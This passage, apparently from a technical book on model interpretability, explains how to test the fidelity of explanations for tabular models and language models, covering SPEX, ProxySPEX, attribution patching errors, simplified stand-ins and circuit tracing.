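A fair comparison tunes both models equally and tests them on the same observations, with enough observations to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose a complex classifier is right one percentage point more often than a GA2M on 1,000 test cases, and exactly one of the two is right in 5 per cent of cases. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.7 points, so the advantage could easily be chance. Even a real advantage matters only if it changes decisions, and the importance of one point may differ greatly between a hospital and a website.

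Accuracy also misses one of the main benefits of a readable model. Britton retells a well-known case in which researchers predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. A rule-based model showed that asthma lowered the risk, which puzzled the researchers until they considered that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Anyone using the model to decide who needs care first would have put those patients at the back of the queue. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. (A PDP for asthma might have revealed it too, but someone would have had to look.)

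An analyst cannot always replace the model. An auditor examining a bank's system has to explain the decisions the bank made, and a more readable model with the same accuracy may have made different ones. The analyst must then explain the original model using regions and joint effects, and should report how much of the model these explanations fail to reproduce.

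## Applying the checks to neural networks and language models

The checks so far rely on data with named columns and a sample of real rows, such as a table of loan applicants. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which it passes through dozens of layers. The analyst has to choose whether to treat a token, a sentence, or an activation (a number the network computes along the way) as a feature.

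The analyst also has to choose what replaces a missing feature. Replacement values for a column in a table come from other applicants. Researchers replace a word with a placeholder or a different word, and each choice gives a different reference distribution. Neural networks also have far more possible interactions. A single layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs.

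An analyst can still apply the basic diagnostic to a neural network by rebuilding the network's output from an explanation and comparing it with the actual output. How much the analyst learns depends on whether the explanation scores input words, scores internal components or replaces the network with a simpler one.

### Finding words that act together

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" turns praise into criticism. Suppose, to simplify, that a model returns 1 if "never" and "fails" are both visible or both hidden, and −1 if only one is visible. The output is the product of two signs, one for each word, so no sum of separate word scores can reproduce any of its variance.

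Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this sentence to motivate a method for finding such interactions in long texts. They hide random sets of words and record the output. For a classifier, the output is the score of one class. For generated text, it measures how probable the model still finds its original answer. If each word is hidden independently with probability 1/2, the functional ANOVA decomposition has a simple form:

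$$f(s) = \sum_T F(T)\prod_{j\in T} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 or −1 depending on whether word $j$ is visible, and each group of words $T$ has a single coefficient $F(T)$. The variance of each term is $F(T)^2$. Mathematicians call this a Fourier transform.

A text of 300 words has $2^{300}$ groups of words, so SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and searches for those. It queries the model on a family of 256 masks (patterns of hidden words), chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins and the outputs reveal only the sum in each bin. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient.

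To find out which words a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX switches some words between visible and hidden in every mask and queries the model again. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. SPEX switches overlapping sets of words chosen with an error-correcting code, so it needs only 45 rounds for groups of up to about five words, compared with 300 if it switched one word at a time. It then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other bins, which may uncover more coefficients. With three families of masks, SPEX makes $3 \times 256 \times 46 = 35{,}328$ model calls for one text.

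Kang and colleagues measured the fidelity score on 10,000 new random masks per text. The features were words in DROP and sentences in HotpotQA, which are both question-answering data sets.

| Texts | SPEX | Linear regression on masks | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Movie reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
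| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

LIME scored almost the same as the linear regression. Because the masks hide words independently, the regression estimates the best additive summary, and its score is close to the share of variance that additive effects explain. In the longer reviews, about 38 per cent of the variance therefore comes from interactions, and SPEX recovers a little over a third of that. On DROP texts of 256 to 511 words, SPEX hardly improves on the regression, and both leave more than half of the variance unexplained.

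SHAP's scores look very poor partly because the test uses a different reference distribution. The version of SHAP tested here gives the most weight to masks that hide nearly all of the words or hardly any, while the test masks hide about half. In a 300-word review, a random test mask practically never hides fewer than 100 words. The scores therefore provide little evidence about small edits, such as deleting one sentence, which readers are more likely to ask about.

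Editing the input is a useful second check on an explanation. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. The explanation method SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may strain someone who hasn't stretched. That sentence should make the right answer easier, but deleting it raised the accuracy to 20.8 per cent.

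### Using boosted trees to save model calls

Tens of thousands of calls per text are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by about a factor of ten. They observed that when a group of features interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. If "not", "very" and "good" interact, for example, some pairs of these words probably do too. In 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one feature from each group in turn. More than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

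Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning functions with this structure. ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks, trains boosted trees to predict its output from the masks, and computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fidelity. On average, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear model. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the total speed-up over SPEX was only about threefold for a small model and fivefold for a larger one.

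The method performs poorly when a large interaction occurs without smaller ones. In the three-sign model, for example, no first split improves a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness on synthetic functions made of ten random five-way interactions. Low fidelity on new masks would reveal the problem, as it does for a tabular explanation.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. Using ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove left the model more accurate than using a linear model to choose them. The test set had only 111 questions, though, so the standard error of each accuracy is between 4 and 5 percentage points.

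### Patching activations and approximating the result

Activation patching is the usual way to measure the effect of one internal component. The analyst chooses two similar prompts, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and the same text with one name swapped. The model processes the first prompt, but the analyst replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt and recomputes everything after it. If $a$ is the original activation, $a+\delta$ the replacement and $M$ a score such as the preference for "Mary" over "John", the effect is

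$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

This is a forward marginal effect with an activation in place of a column. It is exact, but it needs a separate run for each component, so testing all the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 extra runs per prompt. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear approximation. One backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla M$ for every component, and the estimated effect is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. Like any linear approximation, the estimate can be inaccurate when $\delta$ is large.

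Saturation shows how bad the error can be. An attention head gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. With two tokens, the weight of the first is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between their scores. At $z = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. Suppose that a patch lowers $z$ by 8:

| Calculation | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
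| Real patch | −0.88 |
| Slope at the starting point | −0.02 |
| Slope and curvature at the starting point | −0.10 |
| Slope and curvature, recomputed in five steps | −0.92 |
| Slope halfway along the patch | −0.84 |

Attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point and misses nearly all of the effect. *AtP* (2024) introduced a partial fix that computes the new attention weight exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

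Attribution patching can also miss a head when its estimated effects cancel. Suppose a head raises the score by 2 through one route, and the gradient predicts a fall of 2 through another. If the second route levels off and lowers the score by only 1.5, the head has an effect of 0.5, but attribution patching returns zero.

The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which, with such a weak correlation, means that the two sets of scores have practically the same spread. The slope therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look twice as important as they are. The paper does show one connection whose effect levels off along the way, so the tangent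 overestimates it.

### How curvature identifies unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that correcting the patched component alone is not enough, because most of the error arises in the layers after it. They split the error into a curvature term and a remainder:

$$\Delta - \nabla M\cdot\delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{remainder},$$

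where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimated effect. Computing it takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass, and they suggest flagging components with a score above 0.3. In the attention example, the score is 4, so the threshold correctly flags the component, even though adding the curvature term corrects little of the error.

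On Pythia-410M, a small language model, this threshold flagged 40 per cent of the components, including 89 per cent of those whose relative error exceeded 50 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large, though this was roughly twice the rate among all components, which was about 16 per cent. The score therefore works as a screen that takes little compute, but a flagged estimate still needs checking.

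Zhang and Wang also tested the correction. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The name task is the one described above.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
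| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step version works well on the first two rows. For Pythia, one correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang write that one correction lowers the error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but the reduction exceeds 62 per cent in only one of the 14 comparisons in their main results.

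Their explanation does not easily account for the results on the factual tasks. For a smooth network, following the gradient in enough small steps must recover the real effect. Yet on these tasks five steps barely reduce the error, and for Gemma-2-9B they are no better than one. Most of the error probably comes from something other than curvature near the starting point, such as very abrupt changes along the path or a mismatch between the estimate and the real patch.

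Still, the correction can change which components a researcher reports. One attention head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest real effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 would have left it out. The correction moved the head, which had a reliability score of 1.32, up to 12th.

### Spending a few real patches well

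Patching a component measures its true effect, and so also the error in its attribution patching estimate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use this error, an explanation residual, to correct the estimates for components they have not patched.

For a single prompt, they divide the components into eight groups by estimated effect size and patch a small sample from each group. If most of the sampled errors have the same sign, adding their median to the remaining estimates should improve them. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

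The sample has to represent the components that remain. When Zhang and colleagues computed the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction raised the error in eight of nine settings, and almost doubled it in two. An analyst who checks only the most important-looking components learns whether those estimates are right, but can't assume that the others have similar errors. (Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the correction mainly improves the many small ones.)

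Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. On a factual-completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in each component's estimated average effect by 75 to 79 per cent, without running any real patches on the new prompts. On the name task with Qwen2.5, the same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this increase to selection bias. They had checked the largest estimates on each earlier prompt against real patches, so the errors they recorded for a component came mainly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large.

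Patching components one at a time can miss interactions between them, even when each patch is perfect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses patching in both directions to distinguish components that combine like an AND gate, an OR gate or a sum. Suppose two heads produce an answer with a score of 1, and the score is 0 when both take their values from the altered prompt.

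| How the heads combine | Fall when one head is altered | Rise when one head is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst who altered heads only one at a time would conclude that neither head in the second row matters. This is the substitution problem that Oh described for loan applicants, and estimating each head's individual effect more accurately does not solve it.

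### Stand-ins that fail on new data

Researchers can replace a network with a simpler version and study that instead of scoring the network's parts. A common method keeps only the top principal components, the few directions in which the activations vary most.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested simplified stand-ins for small language models trained to handle balanced brackets and to complete code. It compared each stand-in with its original on data similar to the training data and on data that differed systematically from it. The stand-ins were consistently more faithful to the originals on the familiar data. In some cases, the original handled the new data correctly and the stand-in failed. In others, the stand-in did better than the original, which could make a network look more reliable than it is.

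For example, suppose a network tracks brackets nested to any depth, but the familiar texts never nest them more than three deep. A stand-in that treats every depth above three as three agrees with the network on all of these texts and fails on the first text with deeper nesting. Its fidelity score on held-out familiar texts would be perfect, because those texts contain no deeper nesting either.

The variance a component explains is also a poor guide to how much a network needs it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained a simple network to recognise an easy property and a hard property of its inputs. With only the first two principal components of its representations, the network still identified the easy property perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. A plot of the first two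 components would therefore show no sign that the network had learned the hard property.

The test data should therefore include the kinds of input for which people will rely on the explanation, such as longer texts or rarer constructions. As with tabular models, these inputs need no labels.

### Error terms in circuit tracing

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic build a more detailed stand-in for a language model. They replace the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token position separately, with a second network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. This network uses a large dictionary of "features", learned patterns of activation, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

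The simplest check is to run the replacement model by itself. The best replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers process them.

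To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term $y - \hat y$ to the reconstruction at each layer and token, where $y$ is the MLP's real output and $\hat y$ is the reconstruction. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scaling factors at their values for that prompt. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but this is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms guarantee the match, just as SHAP values always add up to the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

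The error terms are more informative when the explanation shows them. The explanation is a graph in which arrows run from the prompt's tokens through features to the output. Each error term is a node with no incoming arrows, so the graph cannot trace its influence back to the prompt. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that travels from the tokens through features. A score of 0.6 means that the other 0.4 starts at error nodes. The replacement score plays a similar role to the fidelity score, but it measures influence inside the corrected model instead of agreement on new inputs.

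Researchers also simplify the graph before reading it. The default settings remove about 90 per cent of the nodes and reduce the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent, so readers need to know the losses from this step too.

Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers set features to chosen values and run the same kind of test.

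Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it, and the error nodes do not reveal this gap. When the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing the attention weights.

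How much this gap matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90 per cent of the effect of swapping a whole internal state, but that changes along directions learned by an algorithm acted largely through those weights. To check a particular prompt, the analyst can repeat the intervention in the original model with the attention weights free to change. If the effect differs clearly from the effect with frozen weights, the graph has left out part of the mechanism.
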